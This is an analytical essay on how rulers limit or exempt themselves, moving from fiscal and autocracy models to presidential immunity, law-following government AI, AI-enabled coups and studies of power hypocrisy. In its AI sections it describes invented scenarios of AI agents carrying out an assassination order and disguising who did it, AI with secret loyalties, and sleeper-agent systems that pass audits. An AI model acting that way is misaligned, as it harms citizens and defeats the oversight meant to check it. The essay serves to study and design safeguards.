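A government can also limit its successors by leaving them debt. Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative Would Run a Deficit*, model a government that wants low public spending and expects to be replaced by an opponent who wants more. The opponent will have to raise taxes to service any debt it inherits, and since taxes do more damage the higher they are, it will choose to spend less than it otherwise would have. The conservative government therefore borrows more than it would if it expected to stay in power, and if it cares enough about holding down its successor's spending, it runs a deficit.

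Alesina and Tabellini (1990), in *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt*, get a similar result when the parties disagree about what to buy rather than how much. For example, a governing party that cares only about schools may face a rival that cares only about roads. If it borrows a pound now, it can spend that pound on schools, but a pound left for next term goes on schools only if the party is still in office, which has probability *p*. It will keep borrowing until an extra pound of schooling today is worth only *p* times what it would be worth next term. Debt therefore rises as the government becomes less likely to stay in office and as the parties' tastes diverge, while a party that is certain to stay has no such reason to borrow.

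Debt works like the delayed rule in the illustration. It shrinks next term's budget for whoever governs, so a government that unexpectedly stays in office has limited its own spending. This limit is more likely to hold than most delayed rules, because creditors outside the government lose money if a successor ignores it. Both models assume that the successor repays, but a successor who can default without much harm is not bound by the debt.

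### The autocrat whose supporters can punish him

In the models so far, the incumbent already has power and worries about losing it. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) starts earlier, with a leader who still needs other people to win power for him. The leader promises to reward them after the victory but, like Elster's Eve, he will be tempted to break his promise once he has what he wants, so they won't fight for him.

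Myerson imagines an island whose ruler collects a steady income until a challenger defeats him. A leader with *n* captains defeats a rival with *m* captains with probability *n*<sup>*s*</sup>/(*n*<sup>*s*</sup> + *m*<sup>*s*</sup>), where *s* measures how much numerical superiority helps. In his worked example *s* is 1.5, so a leader with twice as many captains wins about 74% of the time. The island yields 90 a year (taking his unit of time as a year), challengers arrive every five years on average, each battle costs a captain 5, and everyone discounts the future at 5% a year.

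A captain will fight only if his promised pay makes up for the cost of battle and the risk of ending up on the losing side. When both sides have 30 captains, each captain needs 2.5 a year, so the wage bill is 75, five-sixths of the ruler's income. The ruler can expect to keep the remaining 15 each year for as long as he survives. Discounted for time and the risk of defeat, that income is worth 100 to him.

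If he stops paying, he keeps all 90 until the next challenger arrives and finds him without an army, which is worth 360. That is much more than the 100 he gets by paying, so no captain should believe his promise, and he will get no captains. But if the captains meet regularly, hear each other's complaints and can depose him as soon as he cheats one of them, cheating is worth nothing. He will then pay, and they will believe him. His prospects on the eve of battle are worth 50 (an even chance of 100), compared with zero if the captains cannot remove him.

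A leader can recruit against a larger rival when his captains can act together against him. Myerson calls a leader absolute if his captains can't communicate, so that only the man he cheats deserts him. Such a leader can't raise any force against a rival with more than about 12 captains. With a weak court, the captains can communicate and all desert him at the next battle, but they can't remove him sooner. This raises his limit only to about 16. A strong court can depose him at once, which lets him recruit against a rival with as many as 38. A weak court is especially little use when challengers are rare, because a ruler who seldom needs his supporters has little to fear from their desertion.

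For this officeholder, *c* is larger than anything an exemption could offer, because he has nothing to exempt himself from until he has won. Before the battle, 30 captains is the best number for him against a rival with 30, but once he is safely in power, he would rather have about 23. If he could wait until then to decide whether there should be a court, he would choose not to have one.

That is the weak point in the model as an account of real autocrats. Myerson mentions Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, who terrorised their own courtiers, and suggests that an established tyrant can do this by spreading so much suspicion that nobody dares to coordinate against him. In his model this can happen only if early supporters misjudged the leader, so he treats such tyrannies as exceptional. But ambitious men work hard to mislead their supporters, so a realistic version would give the leader some chance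 of fooling his captains. That would reduce what he gains from giving them power over him. The argument also assumes that the leader needs captains, which AI may change.

Meng reaches a compatible conclusion in *Accessing the State*. In her model, a ruling party or cabinet restrains a dictator only if it gives other members of the elite access to the state, which makes them able to challenge him. Studies of authoritarian regimes often assume instead that such institutions restrain him merely by existing. A council that can only advise would be even weaker than Myerson's weak court.

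Even a strong court protects only a limited group. Myerson notes that if the courtiers regard certain people as outsiders, the leader can cheat those people without losing any trust at court. A written constitution restrains him if his supporters would react to a breach of it as they would to his cheating one of them. He may encourage this by praising the constitution while he recruits them. His supporters' suspicion of a man who breaks his word then protects ordinary citizens, who have no power of their own to restrain him. If the courtiers insist on equal shares, they will want fewer people to share with. In the worked example, a group of equals settles at 18 members, compared with the 30 captains who serve a single leader.

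### Why any of these limits hold

The opening illustration assumed that a limit holds once someone has chosen it. Without that assumption, whoever is in office next term will repeal the delayed rule, so when *p* is 0.6 the incumbent's expected payoff drops from 10 to 8, the same as if he had never made the rule. If only the incumbent can repeal it, it becomes the exempting rule and is worth 16.

Hobbes concluded in *Leviathan* that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound." Levinson doesn't go that far, but he thinks most theories of political commitment fail to solve the problem. A theory that relies on a court, an independent agency or a federal structure to enforce a limit must also explain why the people who want to break the limit don't get rid of that institution. Such a commitment works only if the people who receive the power want to use it as intended, and if the arrangement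 that gives it to them is harder to undo than the original promise. Scholars have explained the first condition better than the second.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain the extension of the vote in nineteenth-century Britain as a way for the rich to commit to redistribution. The poor could threaten revolution only occasionally, so the rich could have broken a mere promise once the threat had passed. The vote gave the poor lasting power. Levinson asks why a rich elite that could cancel redistribution couldn't cancel the vote as well. The Federalists ran into this problem when they tried to entrench themselves in the American courts before leaving office in 1801. Jefferson's party repealed their judiciary act, began impeaching their judges and frightened the Supreme Court into submission.

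Levinson collects several answers from the social sciences. One is coordination. Holmes saw that people benefit from a settled way of making decisions, and this benefit also gives them a reason to keep one they dislike. With a clear rule, they also all know when to act against a ruler who breaks it. In Myerson's court, for example, each captain abandons a ruler who cheats because he expects the other captains to do the same. A second answer is reciprocity, which sustained the bargain between the parties that alternated in power.

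His other mechanisms take time to work. Parties, lawyers and lobbyists put effort into learning to work an institution, and that effort would be wasted if the institution disappeared. Institutions also create groups that defend them. A market in pollution permits enriches firms that will fight to keep the permits valuable, and people who have gained the vote don't vote to give it up. Eventually most people stop imagining alternatives. Chafetz's *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, a reply to Levinson, adds that some officials keep to constitutional limits because they believe they have a moral obligation to be ruled by the community's judgment of the public good. That seems right about some officials, but a limit also has to hold against officials who don't feel that obligation.

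A new limit has no habits or vested interests to support it yet, so in its first years it depends on coordination and reciprocity. It is therefore weakest when the incumbent who accepted it may still be in office and regretting it. Making the limit formally harder to repeal only partly solves this. Sánchez-Cuenca observes that the conditions that make a commitment hard to break usually make it hard to adopt as well. If a law needs the consent of several hostile parties, repealing it will also need their consent, but they may never agree to pass it. He finds a similar trade-off in delegation. Giving more independence to the body that holds a ruler to his word makes him more credible, but it also makes it easier for that body to use its power against him for its own purposes, so he can have a legitimate reason to keep control of it.

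An exemption can also grow stronger over time, because Levinson's mechanisms entrench whatever is already in place, whether or not it benefits anyone else. His example is James Michael Curley, four times mayor of Boston, who by one account used harsh redistribution and inflammatory rhetoric to drive out the richer voters who opposed him, making each election safer for him than the last. In the terms of the illustration, he was raising his own *p*, and an incumbent who can do that needs less insurance every year.

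## How AI changes the choice, and what an exempt leader can do with it

Even a ruler who has made his own re-election safe, as Curley tried to, needs other people to carry out his orders. Prosecutors may never enforce a ban on warrantless wiretaps against a president, but a technician has to operate the wiretap, and he can refuse, tell a journalist, or ask a lawyer whether he might go to prison. A president who binds only his subordinates therefore also limits himself, as long as he needs them.

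### Immunity for the president, liability for the soldier

American lawyers have argued about how much this protects the country since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. United States* (2024). A federal grand jury had indicted Donald Trump on four counts after he left office. According to SCOTUSblog's page on the case, the justices voted six to three to give former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional authority, at least presumptive immunity for all other official acts, and no immunity for unofficial ones. Justice Sotomayor wrote in her dissent, quoted in The Washington Times (2024), that the president in her Seal Team Six example would be "immune."

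Some lawyers think she misread the majority. Ned Foley argued in Lawfare two weeks later that nothing Chief Justice Roberts wrote warranted the fear. Goldsmith (2024), in *The Relative Insignificance of the Immunity Holding in Trump v. United States*, also rejects her reading, but argues that even if she were right, a lawless president would struggle to find anyone to carry out the order, because the next president could still prosecute the soldiers. Goldsmith once headed the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. In Lawfare he recalls that the threat of criminal sanctions against subordinates was "a very powerful check" on officials. His example is Stellar Wind, a programme of warrantless wiretapping and bulk data collection. The Justice Department declared in May 2004 that about half of it had to stop.

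A post on the legal blog Balkinization, *How Important Is Presidential Immunity* (2025), adds that the threat of prosecution never deterred presidents especially well. If so, it always mainly deterred the people below them.

This check has gaps. A president can pardon people who break federal law for him, and his successor then can't prosecute them for it. Morrison (2025), in *All the President's Men*, complains that commentators have largely overlooked what the ruling means for subordinates, because many believe it doesn't affect them. *Writing a Rule for the Aegis*, a *Yale Law Journal* article, argues that the Court's reasoning could support criminal immunity for subordinates too. The Court wanted to stop the fear of prosecution from making presidents timid, and the same argument applies to officials whose help a president needs.

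Whether subordinates can be punished for carrying out a president's immune act depends on what kind of immunity the Court created, as Vázquez (2025) explains in *What Is Trump Immunity?* If the criminal law doesn't apply to the president's act, the act is legal, and subordinates who carry it out within the scope of the immunity are safe as well. If the immunity only spares him punishment, the act may still be a crime, and courts can punish the people who carried it out. Vázquez finds the Court's opinion, written by Chief Justice Roberts, unclear on this. It seems to support the first reading for the president's exclusive powers, but is harder to interpret where Congress may regulate what the president does. Justice Barrett's concurrence suggests the first reading.

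The difference between the two readings could matter more for AI systems than for people. Suppose the immunity did cover the assassination order. An AI system that refuses only illegal orders would refuse it on the second reading but might have no ground to refuse it on the first. A sergeant who had never read the opinion might well refuse the order on either reading.

### When the subordinate is a machine

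*Law-Following AI* moves Sotomayor's hypothetical to 2032 and replaces the SEALs with software. President Palmer is losing the election to Senator Stephens. Her AI advisers can relay her orders directly down the chain of command, in case she can't reach the secretary of defense in a crisis. She uses one of them to order "Cyber SEAL Team Six", a group of AI agents that handles sensitive cyber operations, to kill Stephens. The agents look up his travel plans, take control of his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge in Michigan. They imitate the coding style of foreign hackers to hide who did it. The order never reaches a human soldier, who would have had a duty to disobey it.

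The story is invented, but it shows which checks disappear when the henchman is an AI. The threat Goldsmith describes wouldn't deter it. The AI also wouldn't testify against its principal for a lighter sentence, and he might be able to erase its memory. It could hide a crime from him so that he could plausibly deny knowing about it. If he has immunity, it also has less reason to be careful on his behalf.

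The same gap affects people far from the presidency. The paper gives the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, he can't, because the statute covers only persons. He can't sue the medical staff either, because they believed the forged note. In some states, sovereign immunity also protects the state itself, so he has nobody to sue.

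A leader with loyal AI systems could start within the law. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that governments have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce minor laws strictly against his opponents and leave his supporters alone. He could also replace the staff of bodies meant to check him, such as an electoral commission. If citizens went on strike, AI workers could do some of their jobs. He wouldn't need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could stop other forces from intervening.

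After that he could replace the people who had helped him. Myerson's captains can hold a leader to his promises because he will need them in the next battle and they can remove him before it. A leader whose machines can fight for him does not need the captains, and they cannot remove him. The report's scenarios assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and political strategy. In April 2025 it noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought this plausible within five or ten years.

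### Duties without personhood

*Law-Following AI* proposes designing AI agents so that refusal is possible again. The law would treat them as "legal actors", meaning entities to which it attributes actions and on which it imposes duties, without having to give them rights. Lawyers are used to the reverse, since young children have many rights and few duties, and the paper argues that duties can also exist without rights. If a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would seem reasonable to require it to do so.

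One objection is that most crimes require a state of mind, and it is doubtful whether software has one. The paper argues that courts can't see into human minds either, so they infer intent from outward facts. They could treat an AI system as knowing whatever someone had entered into it, or look at its instructions and the reasoning it wrote out before acting. That seems good enough for a rule about refusing orders, because if a system is instructed to rig an election, nobody needs to settle whether it has intentions of its own.

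The proposal gives priority to central parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law, without requiring perfect obedience to every law. It would let agents take some legal risk, because an agent that stopped whenever it saw a possible violation would be of little use to a government.

*Law-Following AI* suggests that anyone who wants to deploy an AI agent in government should have to demonstrate that it follows the law before getting permission. This makes sense because penalties after the event don't deter someone who expects to control the prosecutors by then. But the effect depends on which examiner grants permission. If she works for the president and he can dismiss her, the requirement will bind his agencies but leave him free to deploy what he likes. An examiner who answers to the legislature or the courts could bind him too.

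A government could also decide not to use AI agents at all. The paper takes no firm position on when that would be right, but it lists some drawbacks. Citizens would miss out on better services, and regulators may need trusted AI to supervise untrusted AI. Competition from foreign governments might also force the government to reverse its decision, and it might then deploy AI in a hurry, which is when Forethought thinks safeguards are most likely to fail.

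### Why leaders will want loyal systems

Forethought expects institutional leaders, even those not planning a coup, to press for AI that is loyal to them, because it would help them with their ordinary goals. A president elected on a promise to change a policy can fairly complain if officials stall, and he'll find software that carries out his orders promptly very attractive. He may also have a respectable argument for it, since it sounds natural that military robots should obey a head of state who commands the armed forces.

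It is also hard to specify what the robots should do instead. Laws, orders and ethical norms conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what the law is. In one of the report's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival power trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first, so they will obey some illegal orders. In another, a popular president demands that AI throughout the executive branch put his directives first and check only minimally for legality. Officials resign and the media protest, but the courts let him go ahead.

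Most of the rules that Forethought proposes would apply to whoever is in charge. AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties into other systems. Government AI should not serve partisan interests. The armed forces should buy from several independent developers, and no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Junior officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, or orders to large groups could require approval from several people, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. More speculatively, Forethought suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens.

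The command rules don't rely on the software's judgment alone. They make the leader depend again on people who can say no.

### Do leaders sit behind a veil of ignorance?

Forethought suggests why leaders might accept such rules. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing their society's principles from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they would hold in it. Forethought claims that powerful leaders, too, would want firm safeguards against such coups if they had to choose this way.

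The argument works for people who have no idea which of them will gain the power. Suppose that one of ten people will be able to seize power with AI. If that person does, they gain 100 and each of the others loses 50. If all ten have an equal chance of being that person, each can expect 10 − 45 = −35, so they will all prefer a rule that stops everyone. Now suppose that one of them is president and has a 60% chance. She can expect 60 − 20 = 40, so she does better without the rule.

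Some presidents would gain nothing from seizing power. Forethought believes that almost everyone would find a coup abhorrent, including people with the power to prevent one. A president who feels that way should want the rule whatever her chances. The veil therefore adds little to a decent leader's reasons for supporting the rule. It also fails to persuade an ambitious leader who is confident of her position, even though she is the leader it is most important to bind.

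Real incumbents know who they are, but a leader near the end of his last term can't be sure who will hold office when AI becomes capable enough to help with a coup. He also has more than electoral opponents to worry about, since the report names the heads of AI companies and senior military officers as possible coup leaders. A president who can't tell whether his own drones have a hidden loyalty to their manufacturer has a strong interest in independent audits. These threats give him a reason to bind manufacturers and generals, but they give him a reason to bind himself only if those groups, or the legislature, can refuse a rule that exempts him.

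Two of the report's other arguments don't depend on the veil. The first is that many people might seize power only if they happened to get the chance, so safeguards could prevent most attempts by keeping such chances from arising. This seems right, and it suggests that even a rule a determined leader could remove is worth having. The second is that powerful actors who agree now that nobody should seize power can later keep each other in check. Like Stephenson's bargain between competing parties, this agreement won't hold once one of them no longer has anything to fear from the others.

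### One election rule in four drafts

Suppose a country adopts the rule "government AI must refuse orders that break election law". An AI system maintains the national electoral roll, and election law forbids changes to the roll in the 90 days before a vote unless a court orders them. The chief executive expects to lose narrowly. On the night before the election, he orders the system to remove 200,000 voters in districts that favour his opponent.

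The table shows how the system responds under four drafts of the rule. It also covers what happens when a minister gives the same order without the chief executive's approval, and when the next chief executive gives it at the following election.

| Draft | Chief executive, tonight | Minister, tonight | Next chief executive, next election |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Binds everyone now | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
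| (b) Binds holders of the office from next term | Obeys | Obeys | Refuses |
| (c) Binds agencies but not the chief executive | Obeys | Refuses | Obeys |
| (d) Binds everyone, but the chief executive can waive it | Refuses until he waives | Refuses | Refuses until he waives |

Under draft (a), the 200,000 can vote as long as the refusal lasts until the polls close. The chief executive can look for a clerk to edit the roll by hand, but then he again needs somebody who can refuse, leak or face prosecution. He can also tell the engineers to change the system, but if any change requires a week of testing and the electoral commission's signature, it will come too late.

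Draft (b) might be a tolerable compromise on some subjects, but it is a bad one for election law, because breaking the law helps decide who holds the office next. If the purge works, the chief executive wins and the rule starts to apply to him, but he has a whole term to repeal it before the next election. If the purge fails, his opponent takes office under a limit that never applied to him. A delayed limit is supposed to appeal to an incumbent because it protects him if he loses, but this one also leaves him free to cheat to avoid losing.

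Draft (c) would be the easiest for him to present as a reform. It stops ministers, generals and disloyal civil servants from rigging the vote, and on most days the system follows election law exactly. On this night it strikes the names off the roll. In the morning an official notices and tells the system to put them back. Restoring them without a court order would also break election law, so the system refuses. The rule let the chief executive break the law and now stops his subordinate from repairing the damage. The exemption would have been less useful to him if people had maintained the roll, because it would not have covered the clerk who deleted the names.

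As in the earlier calculation, an incumbent who fears his rival may still prefer (b) to (c).

How well draft (d) protects the election depends on the terms of the waiver. If he can waive the rule in secret, (d) only adds a step to (c). If he must report each waiver to the legislature within 30 days, the report can arrive after the count. But (d) would protect this election almost as well as (a) if the system notified the electoral commission and every party of a waiver at once, then waited 48 hours before acting on it. A waiver signed on the eve of the election would then take effect after the polls had closed, and one signed a week earlier would give his opponents two days to go to court.

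### Who controls updates and interpretation

All four drafts depend on the system continuing to follow the rule as written. Anyone who can single-handedly retrain or replace the system can make draft (a) work like draft (c) without changing the law.

Forethought suggests that engineers take a digital fingerprint of a model after training and store it in several places, so that others can check whether anyone has altered the model. It also suggests having separate teams control different stages of development and requiring more than one person's permission for access to an unrestricted version. These safeguards protect the rule from the chief executive only if some of the people involved don't answer to him.

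The report also notes that governments can't unilaterally change the terms of service for AI they buy. A company could therefore play a role like that of Elster's bank, which holds its customer to his earlier decision. It would be less reliable than the bank, since a government can threaten a supplier or switch to a more compliant one. A company that can hold a president to the law may also be able to serve its own interests, and Forethought thinks secret loyalties are most likely to benefit an executive at a leading AI developer.

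Fingerprints can't show whether someone has interpreted the law honestly. Forethought considers three ways for a system to handle unclear cases. It could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but they might have had intentions that nobody else could find in the text. It could defer to a committee or a court, but that would give the judges more power than they have now. If a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the legislature and the executive, soldiers would probably ignore it, whereas fully deferential machines would obey. Or the system could decide for itself what the text reasonably means, but then someone might exploit an unforeseen loophole. Forethought doesn't choose among these options, and its firmest advice is to put a great deal of effort into finding cases where the rules fail before anyone relies on them.

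For the electoral roll, an independent court still seems the best of these interpreters, because judges already hear election disputes and both sides can argue before them. The chief executive's own lawyers would be the worst. If the system treated their opinions as final, a one-page memo written that evening could make the purge "lawful", and even draft (a) would not stop it.

### Easier to promise, less reason to promise

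AI could make a leader's promise to obey the law easier to believe. His allies can't test in advance whether a general would refuse an unlawful order, but they could give a government AI system thousands of unlawful orders from imaginary presidents and count how often it refuses. They could later check that the government was still running the same model. If several institutions also had to approve any change to the model, the leader would have given his allies better evidence than an oath that he would keep his promise.

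Testing has limits. Forethought cites experiments with AI "sleeper agents", which hide their true goals until they can act on them. It also fears that outside auditors will miss secret loyalties if the developer has much more capable AI than they do. A system could then pass every test and still obey one man when it mattered, and the tests would lead people to trust him too much.

AI may also reduce a leader's reasons to make the promise, which is the larger difficulty. If machines do more of his fighting and administration, he gains less from being trustworthy. If AI helps him win elections and watch his opponents, he can expect to stay in office and has less use for insurance. On the other hand, losing to a rival with loyal AI would be much worse than losing an ordinary election. But if AI doubles both the value of unchecked power and the harm a rival could do with it, then under the earlier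 formula an incumbent with the same chances of staying in office is as willing to accept a delayed limit as before. If AI also improves those chances, he becomes less likely to accept it.

Leaders are therefore most likely to accept limits while they still depend on people and are unsure of keeping office. Forethought also wants rules early, but its reason is that AI that can help with coups may arrive quickly and good rules will take time to write.

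Making early rules hard to undo is also risky, because they may preserve whatever today's rulers prefer. Forethought warns that the leaders of a successful coup could stay in power indefinitely by using AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals. In a milder case, without a coup, a governing majority could change election law to disqualify many of its opponents' supporters, and then adopt draft (a). The AI system would refuse any official who tried to let them vote, more consistently than human clerks would.

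*Law-Following AI* argues that law is an especially attractive standard for AI in a democracy because democratic legislatures enact it. That argument works only if later legislatures can change the law and AI systems then follow the new version. It would be reasonable to make a few rules very hard to undo, such as the requirement to hold elections and the ban on unilaterally waiving election law. The rest of election law should stay open to ordinary amendment.

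This still lets a majority rewrite election law in its own favour a month before a vote, and an AI system that follows the law would then help carry out the new rules. One remedy is to have changes to election law take effect only after the next election. Delaying a new limit exempts incumbents from it, but delaying these changes would bind them, because they would have to face the voters once more under the old rules.

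## Experiments and surveys on double standards about power

A leader who exempts himself from a rule about government AI may sincerely think he deserves the exemption, and his supporters may agree. Psychologists have studied how power affects a person's standards, mostly by giving students a little power and asking them to judge misconduct. Political scientists have asked voters what they would let a president do and checked whether the answer depends on the president's party.

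### Students with a little power

Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Adam Galinsky ran five experiments on 338 Dutch students for *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (2010). They first asked 61 students to recall a time when they had power or a time when they lacked it. Half the students then rolled two ten-sided dice in a closed cubicle and reported the result, from 0 to 99, as the number of lottery tickets they had won. Honest reports should average about 50, so a higher average reveals cheating, but not who cheated. The other half rated how acceptable it is to overstate travel expenses.

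Students who had recalled having power claimed more tickets than those who had recalled lacking it. They also judged padded expenses more harshly, but that difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08). Because the dice and expenses tests involved different acts, the researchers then asked about the same act in two ways. Some students rated how acceptable it would be if they did it, and others rated how acceptable it would be if someone else did. The table gives the average ratings, where 9 means fully acceptable.

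| Act | Powerful, on themselves | Powerful, on others | Powerless, on themselves | Powerless, on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding when late for an appointment | 7.63 | 6.33 | 7.23 | 7.33 |
| Leaving extra wages off a tax return | 7.57 | 6.63 | 6.84 | 7.70 |
| Keeping a stolen bike that the thief abandoned | 4.43 | 2.93 | 3.16 | 4.70 |
| Keeping the bike, after recalling deserved power or powerlessness | 6.90 | 5.09 | 4.38 | 4.69 |
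| Keeping the bike, after recalling undeserved power or powerlessness | 3.87 | 6.00 | 4.29 | 5.07 |

For the speeding question, the researchers had students play either a prime minister who could direct civil servants or one of those civil servants. The "prime ministers" were more lenient towards themselves than towards others, while the "civil servants" made almost no distinction. In the next two rows, the powerless students were harder on themselves than on others.

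In the last two rows, students who remembered power they felt entitled to excused themselves, while students who remembered power they felt they had no right to were harder on themselves than on others. The paper's explanation is that legitimate power makes people feel entitled to deviate a little from the rules they expect others to follow. If that carries over to government, a president who has won a fair election may be more comfortable exempting himself from the rules than one who knows he stole it.

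About 13 students per group is a small sample for such a broad conclusion, and the groups in the speeding and first bike experiments had only about ten. Each student judged either themselves or someone else, so the experiments compare groups and don't show that any one person applied two standards. The students also didn't have to write rules. Excusing one's own speeding differs from drafting a speed limit that exempts one's own car, and differs even more from demanding AI that will break the law on request.

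### Stapel's fraud and the hypocrisy paper

Stapel's name on the paper raises a more basic worry, because he invented data for many of his publications. Callaway reported in *Massive Fraud Uncovered in Work by Social Psychologist* (2011) that Stapel typically designed an experiment with a colleague, offered to collect the data through his contacts, and returned weeks later with a fictitious file. In a 2013 letter to *The Psychologist*, Willem Levelt, who chaired the inquiry at Tilburg University, put the final count at 55 fraudulent papers among 137 publications, with serious evidence of fraud in ten more.

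The Levelt Committee examined the hypocrisy paper and did not list it among the papers in which it found fraud, though this does not establish that the data are genuine. The committee did list another paper by Lammers and Stapel, on racial bias in legal decisions. Lammers goes further than the committee in a statement quoted in *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, an online review of the research. He writes that the committee cleared all his work on power, and that he had collected the data himself or with co-authors other than Stapel.

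His earlier assurance is weaker evidence than the committee's own examination, which makes fabrication in the hypocrisy paper unlikely. In October 2011 he wrote on his university page that he had gathered or overseen all the data reported there, and that he had left off one article he was unsure about. The university paper, Univers, compared his page with Stapel's publications and found one joint article missing, as it reported in *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny* (2011). The missing article wasn't the one on racial bias, so he seems to have vouched for that paper, which later turned out to contain false data. He says that he was misled, and the investigators concluded that Stapel had acted alone.

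Ordinary unreliability is now the bigger concern. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* reports that other researchers repeated an experiment from a sister paper by Lammers, Janka Stoker and Stapel, with 295 participants instead of 113, and confirmed only part of the result, with considerably smaller effects. Three of the five hypocrisy experiments also rely on asking people to recall a moment when they felt powerful or powerless, and some psychologists doubt that this has dependable effects. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) reply in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* that the effects depend on how easily people can recall such a moment. It remains plausible that power makes people easier on themselves, but the size of the effect in the table is not reliable.

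### Principles before and after the game

Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval studied a situation closer to that of someone choosing a rule. In *Moral Hypocrisy, Power and Social Preferences* (2012), whose abstract appears in *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, they asked people how money should be divided fairly in three games. A week later, the participants played the games for real money and then said again what they considered fair.

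The games give the stronger player different amounts of freedom. In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has to accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. In the trust game, one player hands over money that grows in value, and the other decides how much to give back.

Even when people stated general principles of fairness, they took account of who had the bargaining power. The stronger side adjusted the norm in its own favour, and the weaker side agreed. After playing, people usually changed their view of what was fair, and those who had behaved more selfishly and had more bargaining power accounted for most of the change. These players had stated their principles a week earlier, behind something like Rawls's veil of ignorance, but many still revised them once they had something to gain.

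People departed further from what they had said they would do when they played the dictator, or the second player in the trust game, than when they played the ultimatum game. The recipient in a dictator game has to accept any split, while the recipient in an ultimatum game can reject a greedy offer and leave both players with nothing. An incumbent whose rivals can refuse any rule that exempts him is in a position like that of the proposer in an ultimatum game, so they may be able to hold him closer to what he said was fair. If he controls enough loyal AI to ignore their refusal, he can impose the rule he prefers, as the dictator can impose a split.

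Rustichini and Villeval cite experiments by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang in which people behaved much less fairly when the link between their choice and the outcome was obscured. Many seem to have cared more about looking fair than about producing a fair result. A leader with the same preference would leave "except the president" out of an AI rule but keep control of how the rule is interpreted.

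Tal Eyal and Nira Liberman's research, also quoted in *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, found that people judged the same moral transgression more severely when they imagined it happening next year than when they imagined it happening tomorrow. Officeholders may therefore find it easier to support a strict rule for a future president's AI, even if they haven't calculated that they will have left office by then. They would think about the distant case in terms of principle, but if the rule started tonight, they would think about the particular orders they want to give.

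### Voters whose party holds the presidency

Citizens apply double standards to power they don't hold. Gabor Simonovits, Jennifer McCoy and Levente Littvay call this "democratic hypocrisy", meaning that people's approval of breaking democratic norms depends on how much they like the party in power. An ordinary poll can't easily separate this from a general taste for strong leaders, because only one party holds the presidency when the poll is taken. *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-Group Threat* (2022) therefore used survey experiments with hypothetical scenarios in which either party could be in power. Respondents supported violations more when the scenario put their own party in power. An early version, *Democratic Hypocrisy* (2020), found Republicans more approving than Democrats whichever party governed, but members of both parties applied the double standard.

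People may answer differently about a real president than about a hypothetical one. Littvay, McCoy and Simonovits (2024) checked this in *It's Not Just Trump*, using surveys taken under four presidents, from George W. Bush to Joe Biden. The surveys asked whether there could sometimes be enough justification for the president to shut down Congress. About 11% of partisans whose party did not hold the presidency said yes, and the figure was about 16 points higher among those whose party did.

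The double standard was much larger when the government was divided, meaning that the president's opponents controlled at least part of Congress. Under unified government, an estimated 22% of the president's partisans could accept a shutdown, compared with 12% of his opponents. Under divided government, the figures were 35% and 9%. People therefore seem most willing to remove a check when it is obstructing their side. However, the estimates come from only seven survey waves, and support was highest among Republicans in the second half of Donald Trump's first term, so one unusual period may explain part of the result.

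The team also asked about sixteen violations of democratic norms, from enlarging the Supreme Court to banning protests and ignoring court rulings. They surveyed 1,559 people in August 2020, under Trump, and 1,058 in December 2021, under Biden. Average support for these violations fell by 13.6 points among Republicans and rose by 10.6 points among Democrats. Across both surveys, the parties differed by only 3 points, 34.1% to 31.1%. The exact figures are rough, because much else changed in those sixteen months and the respondents came from a non-random online panel. Contrary to the overall pattern, Republicans became more willing to accept candidates who reject election results once their own party had lost the presidency.

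The voters who most want a limit on presidential AI therefore usually belong to the party that doesn't hold the presidency and so can't sign the limit into law. If the presidency changes parties at the next election, the two sides may switch arguments.

### Distrust whoever holds office

Evidence from Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski seems to point the other way. In *Unilateral powers, public opinion, and the presidency*, they report low support for unilateral presidential powers in four national surveys. Attitudes were stable over time and depended partly on people's belief in the rule of law. Their book *No Blank Check* (2022) adds surveys and experiments from 2017 to 2020. They argue that Americans' reverence for the constitution and its checks and balances makes them sceptical of executive power whichever party holds it. Rudalevige (2024), reviewing the book, notes that partisanship still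 plays a role.

*The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, summarised by PoliSciData, reports three nationally representative experiments on different policies. People reacted more negatively to a policy when the president achieved it unilaterally than when Congress legislated it.

The two bodies of work conflict less than their titles suggest, because Simonovits and his colleagues mainly measure a difference between partisans, while Reeves and Rogowski emphasise the overall level of support. Even under divided government, about 65% of the president's own partisans rejected any justification for closing Congress. In the sixteen-item surveys, a majority opposed each violation except governing by executive order. Reeves and Rogowski, in *Public Opinion Toward Presidential Power* (2015), found that people who approved of the president were more willing to grant him powers, though partisans disagreed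 much more about the president himself than about the powers of his office.

Wording probably explains some of what remains. Asking what "presidents" should be able to do prompts people to think about the office, including who will hold it next, while putting their own party in charge makes them think about what they could win. Respondents asked whether there could "sometimes" be enough justification can also imagine a terrible emergency, so saying yes commits them to very little.

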